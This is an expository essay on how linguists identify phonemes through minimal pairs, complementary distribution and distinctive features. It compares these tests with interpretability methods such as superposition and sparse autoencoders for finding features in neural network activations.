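# Minimal pairs and complementary distribution as tests for discrete units in speech and in neural activations

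## What are phonemes, and what are features in a neural network?

A phoneme is a unit of a language's sound system that can distinguish one word from another. Linguists identify phonemes mainly with two tests. The first looks for a minimal pair, which is two words that differ in meaning and in only one sound. The English words *pin* and *bin* differ only in their first consonant, so linguists count /p/ and /b/ as two phonemes of English. The second test looks for complementary distribution, in which two sounds never occur in the same surroundings. Similar sounds in complementary distribution may be variants of one phoneme.

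A neural network such as a language model turns a text into long lists of numbers, and each list mixes many pieces of information about the text. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, want to break these lists into parts that a person can name, which they call features. Their usual methods come from the mathematics of sparse signals, which does not include the concept of a minimal pair.

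### Phones, phonemes and allophones

A phone is a speech sound as a speaker pronounces it. Linguists write phones in square brackets and phonemes between slashes. A speaker who holds a palm in front of the mouth can feel a puff of air after the *p* in *pin* but not after the *p* in *spin*. Phoneticians call the puff aspiration and mark it with a small raised h, so *pin* begins with [pʰ] and *spin* contains plain [p].

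English speakers usually hear [p] and [pʰ] as the same sound and spell both with the letter p. The introductory textbook *Language Files* (Dawson, Hernandez and Shain, 2022) defines a phoneme as a set of speech sounds that speakers perceive as variants of the same sound. Each member of the set is an allophone of that phoneme, so [p] and [pʰ] are allophones of English /p/.

The environment of a phone is what comes before and after it, whether that is another sound or the edge of the word. In *spin*, [p] comes between [s] and a vowel, while in *pin*, [pʰ] comes at the beginning of the word, before the same vowel. English speakers use [pʰ] at the beginning of a word and [p] after [s]. A speaker who pronounced *spin* with the puff of air in [pʰ] would sound odd but would still be saying the same word. Replacing [pʰ] with [b] in *pin*, however, makes the listener hear *bin*. Linguists say that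 two phones contrast when exchanging them in the same environment changes the word.

Which phones contrast depends on the language. In Hindi, aspiration distinguishes [pʰəl], "fruit", from [pəl], "moment", and voicing distinguishes [pəl] from [bəl], "strength". The phones [pʰ], [p] and [b] belong to three phonemes in Hindi but only two in English.

| Phone | Phoneme in English | Phoneme in Hindi |
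|---|---|---|
| [pʰ] | /p/, as in *pin* | /pʰ/, as in [pʰəl] "fruit" |
| [p] | /p/, as in *spin* | /p/, as in [pəl] "moment" |
| [b] | /b/, as in *bin* | /b/, as in [bəl] "strength" |

A phonetician needs to know a language's words to work out how many phonemes it has, even after measuring the puff of air very precisely.

Two phones can also share an environment without contrasting. At the end of *leap*, an English speaker may open the lips audibly after the [p] or leave them closed. Both pronunciations are natural, nobody can predict which one a speaker will choose, and the word is *leap* either way. This is called free variation, and the two phones are again allophones of one phoneme. A shared environment therefore doesn't establish a contrast unless swapping the phones changes the word.

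A phoneme is an abstract category that linguists infer from allophones, the sounds that speakers pronounce. Dawson and colleagues point out that a recording contains only allophones.

Phonologists also analyse phonemes into distinctive features, phonological properties such as voicing (vibration of the vocal folds) that separate one phoneme from another. Mannell (2008), in *Phoneme and allophone*, describes English /p/ as a bundle of such properties. It is voiceless, it is formed with both lips, and it is a stop, meaning that the closure blocks the air completely. Adding voicing gives /b/. Moving the closure away from the lips gives /t/ or /k/, and letting air through gives a sound like /f/, /w/ or /m/. Aspiration is the one property in the bundle that can vary without producing another phoneme, and this variation gives the main pair of allophones. In a description of Hindi, aspiration would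 also need a fixed value.

Distinctive features can describe many phonemes with a few properties. Five yes-or-no features allow 32 combinations, though a language need not use all of them. A single consonant also carries several pieces of information at once, because its voicing, place and manner all appear in the same short stretch of sound.

### Activations and directions

In neural network research, the word "feature" has a different meaning, which depends on the idea of an activation. A network processes its input in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those in the layer before. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An activation is the vector, or ordered list of numbers, that the network computes at one layer for one position in its input. In large models, the list is typically thousands of numbers long. One can picture an activation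 as an arrow in activation space, which has one dimension for each number in the list.

In many layers, each entry is the output of one artificial neuron. Some neurons measure a single property of the text, such as whether it is in French or whether it mentions a dog, but many don't, which makes the entries harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

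The usual remedy is to look at directions in activation space instead of single entries. A direction is a fixed pattern across the whole list, for instance "raise entry 3 a little, lower entry 40 by twice as much". A feature, in the sense that interpretability researchers most often use, is a property of the input that the network represents by such a direction. If all features work like this, then every activation is a weighted sum:

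a(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the input, a(x) is the activation the network computes for it, and i runs over the features. The number fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i on this input, and it is zero when the feature is absent. The vector dᵢ is the direction of feature i. It has as many entries as the activation, has length one, and is the same for every input. The sign Σ means that the directions, each multiplied by its strength, are added up. In real networks the equation holds only approximately, and Bricken and colleagues also add a constant vector for the part of the activation that does not depend on the input.

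*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) illustrates the sum with the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". A good representation of the headline should reveal that it is about tennis, it mentions Djokovic, it mentions Nadal, the match was for a championship, the match was played in England, and the victory was decisive. On the linear picture, the headline's activation is a sum of at least six directions, each with its own strength, and nearly all other features have strength zero.

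This picture is called the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stress in *Toy Models of Superposition* that only the step from features to activation is linear. The features' strengths are almost certainly complicated functions of the input, since no simple sum over letters or words will detect a decisive victory.

Elhage and colleagues found it hard to define a feature in general, and they considered three working definitions without firmly committing to any. Some interpretable features also have a more complicated geometry than a single line, according to recent work cited in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026). Treating each feature as one direction is still a good approximation for much of what researchers have studied, and the methods below rely on it.

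### Superposition

A plane has room for two directions at right angles to each other, ordinary space has room for three, and a space of D dimensions has room for D. If a network represented at most D features and kept their directions at right angles, anyone who knew the directions could read the features' strengths exactly. To read the strength of feature i, they would take the inner product of the activation with dᵢ, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The inner product of two vectors of length one is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees.

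There are, however, far more things to represent in text than a layer has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues set out the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, with directions that are only nearly at right angles. They call this superposition. Its price becomes visible when one takes the inner product of dᵢ with the whole sum:

dᵢ · a(x) = fᵢ(x) + Σ fⱼ(x) (dᵢ · dⱼ), where the sum runs over all features j other than i

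The first term is the strength we want to measure. The rest is interference, because every other feature present on the same input contributes to the reading in proportion to its overlap with dᵢ.

Three directions in a plane are enough to show this. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places them at 120° to one another. Their coordinates are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), with the second entries rounded. The inner product of any two is −½. Strengths cannot be negative in this example, so a reader can set every negative reading to zero, an operation called a ReLU.

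| True strengths of features 1, 2, 3 | Activation | Readings along d₁, d₂, d₃ | Readings with negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2, 1, 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |

Two numbers are enough to read three features exactly when only one is present at a time. When two are present, each appears at half its true strength. When all three are present equally, the directions cancel and the activation is the same as for an input with no features, so no method could tell the two cases apart. In the last row, strengths of 2, 1 and 1 likewise produce the same activation as feature 1 alone. Rearranging the directions would not help, because 120° already gives the smallest total squared overlap possible for three directions of equal length in a plane.

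The scheme still works because of sparsity, meaning that most features are absent from most inputs. Suppose each of the three features occurs on one input in a hundred, independently of the others. Then two or more occur together on only about three inputs in ten thousand, and the readings are exact on all the rest. The readings are inexact more often when features tend to occur together.

High dimensions also help, because two random directions in D dimensions overlap by an amount on the order of 1/√D (*SynthSAEBench*, 2026). In 10,000 dimensions that is about 0.01, compared with ½ in the plane. The number of features that fit can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if later layers can only read them linearly, according to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026). This result shows what is possible in principle and is little evidence of how many features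 any trained network has.

Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features at right angles in a plane, neither aligned with a neuron. If the features lie at 45° to the neurons, each neuron responds to both, but the features don't interfere and a rotation separates them. Under superposition, no rotation can separate all the features because there are more features than neurons.

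### The sparse autoencoder

Unlike in the discussion so far, the analyst of a trained network doesn't know the directions in advance and has to estimate them together with their strengths from a large collection of activations. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

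An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For each item in the dictionary, the encoder computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, adds a constant, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. The results are the items' strengths. The decoder multiplies each item's direction by its strength, then adds the products and one constant vector to get â(x), an approximate copy of the original activation. Each learned component, with its firing strength and decoder direction, is called a latent. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on eight billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons.

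Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder so as to make the following quantity small on average:

‖a(x) − â(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is the sum of all firing strengths, times a number λ that the analyst chooses. Without this penalty, an SAE with many latents could copy activations well by firing a great many of them at once. In the last row of the table, the activation (1, 0) has two exact descriptions, one with strengths 1, 0, 0 and one with strengths 2, 1, 1. Their total strengths are 1 and 4, so training favours the first, which uses only one latent. That choice is wrong if the input really did have strengths 2, 1 and 1, and the method relies on such inputs being rare.

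An encoder of this kind quickly estimates the sparsest description, which would take far more computation to find exactly. Bricken and colleagues preferred it partly for that reason. They also worried that a more powerful search might find features that the network itself cannot access.

A latent is an estimate of a feature, and may be a poor one. For example, one feature may be split among several latents. Training an SAE uses no labels and does not depend on what the network later does with an activation. People assign meanings to latents afterwards, usually by looking at the inputs that activate them. This is like sorting speech sounds only by how economical the resulting description is, without testing whether swapping one sound for another changes the word.

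### The common problem

Linguists and interpretability researchers both start from a continuous signal that carries several things at once, and both want a list of discrete units that is short relative to the signal's variety. A few dozen phonemes cover all the pronunciations of a language like English. Interpretability researchers hope to describe each activation with a handful of features, even if the complete dictionary of features is enormous.

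Speech sounds and network features mix in different ways. Sounds overlap in time. In *dean*, the vowel is already nasal because an [n] follows, so a listener gets information about the consonant before it arrives. But a recording still has an order, and a linguist can say what comes before and after a phone even where the boundary is blurred. A network adds its features together in a single vector. Each entry of the activation is then one total, with no earlier or later part that an analyst could assign to a particular feature. A latent therefore has no neighbours in the sense that [p] in *spin* has [s] as a neighbour. It also does not belong to a word whose meaning could change, although the network does have an output that could change.

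Can the two tests that sort phones into phonemes still recover discrete, interpretable units from a neural network's activations? What would have to replace the environment and the word?

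## How do linguists use the two tests to find phonemes?

A linguist starting on an unfamiliar language can hear its phones but doesn't yet know which ones belong to the same phoneme. In Pitta-Pitta, an Aboriginal language of Australia, a careful listener can hear at least eight vowel sounds. Dresher explains in *The Phoneme* (2011) that they make up only three phonemes, /i/, /a/ and /u/. *Marra* means "open", *mirri* means "little girl" and *murra* means "stick", and no fourth vowel contrasts with these in that position. The other differences among the vowel sounds depend on context. In a syllable that ends in a consonant, for instance, /a/ sounds like the vowel in English *bun*.

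In 1934, the American linguist Morris Swadesh published a compact procedure for this kind of reduction. American phonologists spent the next two decades refining it, according to *Phonology in the Twentieth Century* (Anderson, 2021).

### The procedure

Written as an algorithm, the procedure has eight steps:

1. Transcribe a list of words in phonetic detail, and note what each word means.
2. List the phones that occur in them.
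3. Choose suspicious pairs, meaning phones similar enough to be variants of one phoneme.
4. For each pair of phones, look for a minimal pair of words. If there is one, assign the phones to different phonemes.
5. If there is none, write down the environment of every occurrence of both phones and compare the two lists.
6. If the phones are in complementary distribution, group them as allophones of one phoneme.
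7. State a rule for where each allophone occurs.
8. Check the rule against new words, and go back to step 5 if it fails.

The textbook chapter *Phonemic analysis*, from eCampusOntario, works through an example from Georgian, a language of the Caucasus. Georgian has two *l*-like phones. Speakers make the "clear" [l] by touching the ridge behind the upper teeth with the tip of the tongue. For the "dark" [ɫ], they also raise the back of the tongue. Many English speakers use [l] in *leaf* and [ɫ] in *feel*. The data are fifteen Georgian words, one of which contains both phones. In the table, the underscore marks the position of the phone and # marks the edge of a word.

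| Words with [l] | Environment | Words with [ɫ] | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| [vxlet͡ʃʰ] "I split" | x _ e | [leɫo] "goal" | e _ o |
| [t͡ʃet͡ʃxli] "fire" | x _ i | [ɫamazad] "prettily" | # _ a |
| [zarali] "loss" | a _ i | [saxɫʃi] "at home" | x _ ʃ |
| [t͡ʃoli] "wife" | o _ i | [kaɫa] "tin" | a _ a |
| [xeli] "hand" | e _ i | [pepeɫa] "butterfly" | e _ a |
| [kleba] "reduce" | k _ e | [kbiɫs] "tooth" | i _ s |
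| [leɫo] "goal" | # _ e | [ɫxena] "joy" | # _ x |
| | | [ertʰxeɫ] "once" | e _ # |
| | | [xoɫo] "however" | o _ o |

The list contains no minimal pair for [l] and [ɫ], and no environment appears in both columns. This proves little so far, because all sixteen environments are different, even within a column. With so few words, the same pair of neighbouring sounds rarely occurs twice. The linguist therefore must find out which part of the environment matters.

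The preceding sound doesn't separate the two phones. Both occur after [x], [a], [e] and [o], and both occur at the beginning of a word. The following sound separates them completely:

| Following sound | Occurrences of [l] | Occurrences of [ɫ] |
|---|---|---|
| [e] | 3 | 0 |
| [i] | 4 | 0 |
| [a] | 0 | 3 |
| [o] | 0 | 2 |
| [ʃ], [s] or [x] | 0 | 3 |
| none (end of word) | 0 | 1 |

The vowels [e] and [i] are front vowels, which speakers make with the tongue pushed forward, so the rule is that [l] occurs before front vowels and [ɫ] occurs everywhere else. This rule makes phonetic sense because the two phones differ in the position of the back of the tongue. eCampusOntario treats [ɫ] as the default allophone because it occurs in more environments, and writes the phoneme as /ɫ/.

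There are 11,440 ways to place seven [l]s in these sixteen positions, and only one of them puts every [l] before a front vowel. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the linguist picked out the following sound after seeing the data, and textbook writers choose data that have a clean answer. New words are a better test. The rule predicts [ɫ] before every consonant, including those missing from the list. The word for "siege" fits this prediction, since it is pronounced [aɫq’a] and cannot be pronounced [alq’a]. *Standard Georgian*, a phonetic description of the language, likewise lists a single *l* among the language's 28 consonant phonemes.

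### Who decides whether two sounds contrast?

Step 4 requires a speaker of the language, who judges whether a word stays the same when one phone is replaced by another. The linguist either pronounces the word with the replacement or plays two recordings. Seidl and Cristia (2012), in *Infants' Learning of Phonological Status*, count the phones as contrasting even if the result is not a word.

The speaker doesn't need to know what a phoneme is or describe any difference in sound. This helps because adults are worse at telling apart two allophones of one phoneme than two phonemes, according to experiments that Seidl and Cristia review. A speaker who says that two pronunciations "sound the same" may have learned to ignore the difference.

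One minimal pair is enough to show that two sounds contrast, but one word that stays the same when they are swapped doesn't rule out a contrast. English speakers can begin *economics* with the vowel of *beat* or the vowel of *bet* without changing the word, but these vowels belong to different phonemes because *beat* and *bet* are different words. When speakers can use either sound in a word, linguists call it free variation, though the choice often depends largely on social group, the structure of the word and personal habit.

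Sometimes a language has no minimal pair for two phones that a linguist suspects of contrasting. The usual substitute is a near-minimal pair, two words that differ elsewhere too but give the phones the same immediate neighbours. In *pressure* and *pleasure*, for example, [ʃ] and [ʒ] stand between the same two vowels, so neither neighbour can determine which one occurs. If the two phones were allophones, the *r* or *l* near the start of the word would have to determine a consonant two sounds later. This is unlikely but not impossible, since stress or a distant sound occasionally conditions an allophone. A near-minimal pair is therefore slightly weaker evidence than a minimal pair.

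Linguists have to tolerate such gaps because a language's vocabulary is partly accidental. In 1935 the American linguist W. Freeman Twaddell tried to build phonemes strictly from sets of words that differ in one place. Dresher (2015), in *Contrast in Phonology, 1867–1967*, points out that this fails when the sets differ in size. English has *pill*, *till*, *kill* and *bill*, but alongside *pig* and *big* it has no *tig* or *kig*. The two sets therefore don't match, and the [pʰ] of *pig* counts as a different unit from the [pʰ] of *pill*. Twaddell looked for a remedy himself, and the French linguist André Martinet later relaxed the requirement by counting consonants that could occur in a given frame, even if no existing word had them there.

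### Why complementary distribution is not enough

English [h] occurs only at the beginning of a syllable, as in *hat*. The sound at the end of *sing*, written [ŋ], occurs only at the end of a syllable. The two sounds never share an environment, so no minimal pair for them can exist. If complementary distribution were enough to make them allophones of one phoneme, *hang* would begin and end with the same phoneme, which neither linguists nor ordinary speakers accept.

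Other pairs behave the same way. English [pʰ] occurs at the beginning of *pin*, and unaspirated [t] occurs after the [s] of *stop*. These two phones are in complementary distribution for the same reason that [pʰ] and [p] are. A rule that changes a whole series of sounds in one environment puts each changed sound in complementary distribution with several sounds from the other environment, and the table of environments can't show which of those belongs to the same phoneme.

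This is why step 3 limits the search to similar phones. Under Swadesh's rule, when a phone could belong to either of two phonemes, the linguist assigns it to the one it resembles more. The Georgian phones are clearly similar enough, since both are voiced, have the same place and manner of articulation, and differ only in the position of the back of the tongue. By contrast, [h] is voiceless and made in the throat, while [ŋ] is voiced and nasal, with the tongue closing off the mouth at the soft palate.

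Linguists can roughly measure how similar two phones are by counting the distinctive features on which they agree. *Phonology* (Bird, 2002) describes five phones with twelve yes-or-no distinctive features. Of these twelve, [t] agrees with [z] on nine, with [m] on seven, and with the vowel [i] on five. But there is no agreed number at which two phones become similar enough. The count also depends on which features the linguist includes, and it treats them all as equally important.

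The criterion also fits awkwardly with structuralist theory. Ferdinand de Saussure, the Swiss linguist whose lectures inspired structuralism, held that a language is a system of relations in which physical sound plays no part. Scheer (2026) argues in *Phonetics in phonology* that Saussure's structuralist successors nevertheless had to rely on phonetics. The [h] and [ŋ] problem is a good reason to do so, because relations between sounds and environments can't rule out treating those two sounds as one phoneme. Infants may well combine the same two kinds of evidence, since Seidl and Cristia conclude from experiments and computational work that distribution and similarity together guide infants towards the allophones of their language.

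### When a contrast disappears

Two phonemes can contrast in one environment and not in another, as Bird illustrates with Russian nouns. The nominative marks the subject of a sentence, and the dative, which often means "to" or "for", adds *-u*.

| Meaning | Nominative | Dative |
|---|---|---|
| "pond" | [prut] | [prudu] |
| "colour" | [tsvet] | [tsvetu] |
| "bread" | [xlep] | [xlebu] |
| "skull" | [tʃerep] | [tʃerepu] |

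Russian has both [t] and [d], and both [p] and [b], before *-u*, but only the voiceless [t] and [p] at the end of a word. Phonologists call this loss of contrast "neutralisation".

A linguist might first try a rule that voices consonants before a vowel. It correctly turns [prut] into [prudu], but it also wrongly turns [tsvet] into [tsvedu]. The opposite rule, that consonants lose their voicing at the end of a word, works for all four words. Bird applies this rule to underlying forms, which are abstract forms from which the rules derive the pronunciations. He gives "pond" the underlying form *prud* and "colour" the underlying form *tsvet*. Other forms of the same words show that the identical final sounds of [prut] and [tsvet] come from different phonemes.

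The American structuralist Bernard Bloch rejected analyses of this kind in 1941. The Russian words for "mouth" and "kind" are both pronounced [rot], although linguists often write their phonemes as /rot/ and /rod/. Bloch objected that a listener can't tell from the pronunciation which final phoneme the speaker has used. He accepted that one phone could belong to two phonemes in different environments. Many Americans pronounce the middle of *butter* with a quick tap of the tongue, and some use the same tap for the *r* in *throw*. The tap belongs to /t/ between vowels and to /r/ after the *th* sound, so a listener who knows the environment can always tell which phoneme it is.

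Twaddell preferred the more radical option of treating English stops after [s] as separate units, because fewer contrasts are available there. English has *spill*, *still* and *skill*, for example, but no *sbill* to contrast with *spill*. Linguists usually assign the [p] of *spill* to /p/, but Twaddell found as many phonetic reasons to assign it to /b/. Later research supports his doubt that phonetic similarity favors /p/. Seidl and Cristia report an experiment in which one-year-olds could not distinguish the *t* that follows [s] from a *d* at the beginning of a word. The two tests alone don't determine which phoneme the [p] of *spill* belongs to, and the usual answer depends on further assumptions about what makes a good description.

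### What counts as the environment?

Bloch and his colleagues wanted phonemic analysis to be replicable, so that two linguists with the same data and the same explicit instructions would reach the same result without appealing to intuition. Anderson notes that they knew fieldworkers guess, take shortcuts and ask about meanings. They required that a mechanical procedure could, in principle, have led from the observations to the analysis. In 1944 Zellig Harris, who took this programme furthest, named one of its conditions bi-uniqueness. Under this condition, the phonemes must determine the pronunciation, apart from free variation, and the pronunciation must determine the phonemes.

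Kenneth Pike thought this condition was too strict. He developed practical methods for linguists working with Bible translators and wrote the 1947 handbook *Phonemics: A Technique for Reducing Languages to Writing*. He argued that a linguist sometimes needs to know a word's grammar before finding its phonemes. Anderson compares Pike's examples to a German case. German has two *ch* sounds, [x] after back vowels and [ç] in most other places. But *Kuchen*, "cake", has [x], while *Kuhchen*, "little cow", has [ç] after the same vowel. If the environment consists only of neighbouring sounds, these words are a minimal pair and the two sounds are separate phonemes, but if it also includes the boundary between *Kuh* and the ending *-chen*, the sounds are in complementary distribution and belong to one phoneme.

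William Moulton kept the single phoneme without openly mentioning grammar by adding a phoneme of "open juncture", which speakers could pronounce as a short pause or as nothing. It mainly affected the sounds beside it and occurred mostly at grammatical boundaries, so the case for treating it as a sound is weak. The German example shows how much the results of both tests can depend on what the linguist decides beforehand about the environment.

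Harris also applied complementary distribution beyond sounds. The English plural ending is [s] in *cats*, [z] in *dogs* and [əz] in *horses*. Harris grouped such forms into one unit when they had the same meaning and never occurred in the same environment. When grouping phones, linguists look for phonetic similarity instead of shared meaning.

### Which distinctive features separate the phonemes?

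A list of phonemes doesn't show which of their properties distinguish them. The vowel of *bait* is longer and tenser than the vowel of *bet*, and it ends in a glide towards [i]. The English phonetician Henry Sweet noticed in 1877 that these three differences occur together. Other combinations produce odd versions of *bait* or *bet*, but never a third word. One difference would be enough to distinguish the vowels, but the minimal pair doesn't show which one.

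Linguists can also search for minimal differences between phonemes, as they do between words. A distinctive feature then counts as contrastive for a phoneme if another phoneme differs from it only in that feature. Nikolai Trubetzkoy, the leading phonologist of the Prague School, used this reasoning in his *Grundzüge der Phonologie* (1939). He concluded that voicing is not distinctive for French /n/ because French has no voiceless *n*.

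Dresher (2002), in *Determining Contrastiveness*, argues that this method is unworkable. He examines an explicit version that Diana Archangeli formulated in 1988. In it, a linguist describes every phoneme with all the distinctive features, finds the pairs of phonemes that differ in exactly one feature, marks that feature as contrastive for both members, and deletes every feature not marked this way. Dresher tries this on a common system of five vowels. "High" and "low" refer to the height of the tongue, "back" to its position from front to back, and "round" to the lips.

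| Vowel | Full description | What remains if the linguist uses only high, low and back | What remains if the linguist also uses round |
|---|---|---|---|
| /i/ | +high, −low, −back, −round | +high, −back | +high |
| /e/ | −high, −low, −back, −round | −high, −back | −high |
| /a/ | −high, +low, +back, −round | +low | nothing |
| /o/ | −high, −low, +back, +round | −high, −low, +back | −high |
| /u/ | +high, −low, +back, +round | +high, +back | +high |

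With three distinctive features, the five vowels have five different descriptions. Adding a fourth feature, rounding, makes /i/ identical to /u/ and /e/ identical to /o/. Previously, /i/ and /u/ differed only in backness. Now they differ in rounding too, so the difference is no longer minimal and the method deletes both features. A linguist could avoid this by leaving rounding out, but the method is supposed to start from full descriptions, and it gives no grounds for choosing between backness and rounding.

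The method can fail even when no distinctive feature is redundant. Maranungku, another Australian language, has the vowels /i/, /æ/, /ɑ/, /ə/ and /ʊ/. If these are described only by the features high, low and back, /i/ differs in a single feature only from /ʊ/, and /æ/ only from /ɑ/. In both pairs that feature is back, so /i/ and /æ/ are each specified only as "−back" and can't be told apart. They differ from each other in both high and low, but the method doesn't count this difference because it involves two features at once. Whether the method works for a language therefore depends on how its vowels are spread across the possible feature combinations.

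Dresher instead divides the inventory step by step. The linguist begins by treating all the sounds as variants of one phoneme. If any of them contrast, the linguist picks a distinctive feature and splits the group by that feature's values. The linguist repeats this with the next feature on an ordered list, splitting each remaining group that the feature can divide, until every group contains a single phoneme.

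For the five vowels, suppose the order is low, back, high. The first split separates /a/ from the rest, the second separates /i/ and /e/ from /o/ and /u/, and the third separates /i/ from /e/ and /u/ from /o/. Rounding is not needed, because backness already makes the same split. In Maranungku, if the order is back, high, low, the first split groups /i/ with /æ/ and the second separates them by height. The procedure always succeeds if the list contains enough distinctive features to tell the phonemes apart.

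The method's drawback is that the linguist has to choose an order for the distinctive features, and different orders give different descriptions. If voicing comes before nasality in French, /n/ counts as contrastively voiced along with /d/. If nasality comes first, it separates /n/ from /d/, and voicing never applies to /n/. Trubetzkoy sometimes ordered features without noticing that this conflicted with his reasoning about French /n/. In Polabian, an extinct Slavic language, a contrast between two types of consonant disappeared before all front vowels, whether rounded or not. Since the front vowels acted as a group, he put the split between front and back above the split between rounded and unrounded.

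Behaviour of this kind is the best evidence for an order. According to Dresher's history of contrast, phonologists have also tried to keep the description economical and to follow tendencies common to all languages, and the three principles can lead to different orders. Roman Jakobson and Morris Halle, who promoted the approach in the 1950s, never found one order that suited every language they studied. Interest faded after Noam Chomsky and Halle's *The Sound Pattern of English* (1968) gave contrastive distinctive features no special status, though Dresher and others at Toronto later revived the method.

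Dresher's argument does not affect the use of minimal pairs of words. His procedure splits a group of sounds only when some of them contrast, and linguists still rely on speakers' judgements to establish that they do.

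## How can speech yield discrete units when its cues overlap?

Linguists look for phonemes by starting from a transcription, in which *dean* is three symbols in a row and each symbol's neighbours are easy to identify. A recording of *dean* does not divide into three matching pieces, because the sounds overlap.

Researchers at Haskins Laboratories, an American speech research institute, learned this from a failed attempt to build a machine that could read print to blind people. A US government committee chose the institute to lead the work at the end of the Second World War, as Shankweiler and Fowler recount in *Seeking a Reading Machine for the Blind and Discovering the Speech Code*. The researchers gave each letter its own distinctive sound and expected blind users to learn this alphabet much as they had learned speech. The users never did, according to *This Week's Citation Classic*, a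 short memoir by Liberman (1980), one of the researchers.

Speakers produce 10 to 15 phonemes a second, as Fowler, Shankweiler and Studdert-Kennedy (2016) point out in *Perception of the Speech Code Revisited*. Morse code needs about three pulses per phoneme, so it would need 36 pulses a second to convey 12 phonemes, but the ear merges pulses into a low buzz at about 20 a second. Speakers avoid this limit by producing several sounds at once.

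### Coarticulation

Coarticulation is the overlap in time between the movements for neighbouring sounds. To begin /di/ or /da/, a speaker blocks the air with the tip of the tongue behind the teeth. X-ray tracings that Fowler and colleagues reproduce show the tip making the same closure for both syllables. But the body of the tongue already differs in shape, because it is moving towards the vowel while the tip is still making the consonant.

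Because the cues overlap, one stretch of sound carries information about several phonemes. In 1983, Strange, Jenkins and Johnson replaced the middle of spoken consonant-vowel-consonant syllables with silence or noise. Listeners identified the vowels about as well as in intact syllables, even with 65% of the syllable gone. The remaining sound, which came from part of the speaker's movement out of the first consonant and into the last, was enough to identify the vowel.

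Information about a vowel can also arrive well before the vowel itself. Martin and Bunnell cut the [s] or [st] from a recording of /stri/ and joined it to the /ru/ of /stru/, and also did the reverse. Listeners took longer to identify the vowels in the spliced syllables than in intact ones, because the consonants had prepared them for a different vowel.

Coarticulation also gives one phoneme different acoustic cues in different environments. The usual example is the /d/ in /di/ and /du/. On a spectrogram, which plots the energy in a sound at each frequency over time, the resonances of the vocal tract appear as dark bands called formants. When the tongue leaves the closure for /d/, the formants move to their positions for the vowel, and listeners use this movement to identify the consonant. A University of Southern California phonetics page shows that the formants rise from [d] into [i] but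 fall from [d] into [u].

*The motor theory of speech perception revised* (Liberman and Mattingly, 1985) reports that the rising and falling glides sound like two different chirps when played alone, and neither sounds like speech. When each glide is played with its vowel, listeners hear the same consonant in both. The linguist Robert Port published spectrograms of /di/ and /du/ in which the two /d/s seem to have nothing in common.

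Stops may have a constant cue. Liberman and Mattingly note that some researchers look for one in the burst of noise as the closure opens and in the first hundredth of a second of voicing. These researchers think the spectrum of this brief period reliably identifies a stop at the start of a stressed syllable. But listeners can still identify speech sounds without their supposedly constant cues, so they must also be able to use the varying glides.

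### Can anyone cut a phoneme out of a recording?

Liberman and three colleagues drew the early findings together in *Perception of the Speech Code* (1967). They concluded that "definable segments of sound do not correspond to segments at the phoneme level". They argued that speech is a code rather than an alphabet of sounds because a single cue can carry information about successive phonemes. In 1980 Liberman added that in such cases there are "no commutable acoustic segments of phonemic size", meaning no phoneme-sized stretches of sound that can be exchanged for one another.

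The minimal pair test requires exchanging one sound for another. An editor who wanted to move the /d/ of /di/ into a recording of /gu/ would find no good place to cut, because the glide that identifies the /d/ also carries information about /i/. A cut before the glide would leave some of the evidence for /d/ behind. The problem is less severe for other sounds. Martin and Bunnell's listeners could cope with an [s] spliced in from another utterance, though it slowed them down.

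Since listeners do recover phonemes, the 1967 paper proposed that people have a special decoder for speech. In the later version of this theory, Liberman and Mattingly argue that an innate system lets listeners perceive the movements the speaker intended. They compare this to hearing where a sound comes from. The brain uses the tiny difference between the sound's arrival times at the two ears, but the listener hears only a location. Similarly, the listener would hear one tongue movement behind both chirps. The theory remains highly controversial.

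### Do the two tests separate the overlapping cues?

The two tests separate some overlapping cues, but they don't fully explain how linguists get discrete phonemes from continuous speech. English speakers lengthen a vowel before a voiced consonant, so *cap* and *cab* differ in their vowels as well as their final consonants. If a linguist transcribes the vowel length, the words are no longer a minimal pair. The two consonants are also in complementary distribution in these words, because [p] follows the shorter vowel and [b] follows the longer one.

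The linguist can resolve this problem by looking at other words. In *pat* and *bat*, [p] and [b] contrast with no vowel before them, so the difference between them can't depend on the length of a preceding vowel. Vowel length does depend on the following consonant, so the longer and shorter vowels are allophones, and *cap* and *cab* are a minimal pair after all. The linguist can use a similar argument to attribute the nasality in the vowel of *dean* to the following [n].

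In both cases, however, someone had to transcribe the speech as separate vowels and consonants before the linguist could use the tests to reassign a property from one symbol to another.

The tests would work much less well if a linguist treated pieces of sound, such as the chirps, as phones. The rising glide of /d/ occurs before [i] and the falling glide occurs before [u], so they are in complementary distribution and could be allophones. But the rising glide is also in complementary distribution with the glide of /g/ before [u]. As with [pʰ] and [t], the table of environments can't show which pair are allophones of the same phoneme. Similarity helps little, because the two glides of /d/ sound so different. A phonetician avoids the problem by recognising the same consonant in both syllables and writing [d] each time.

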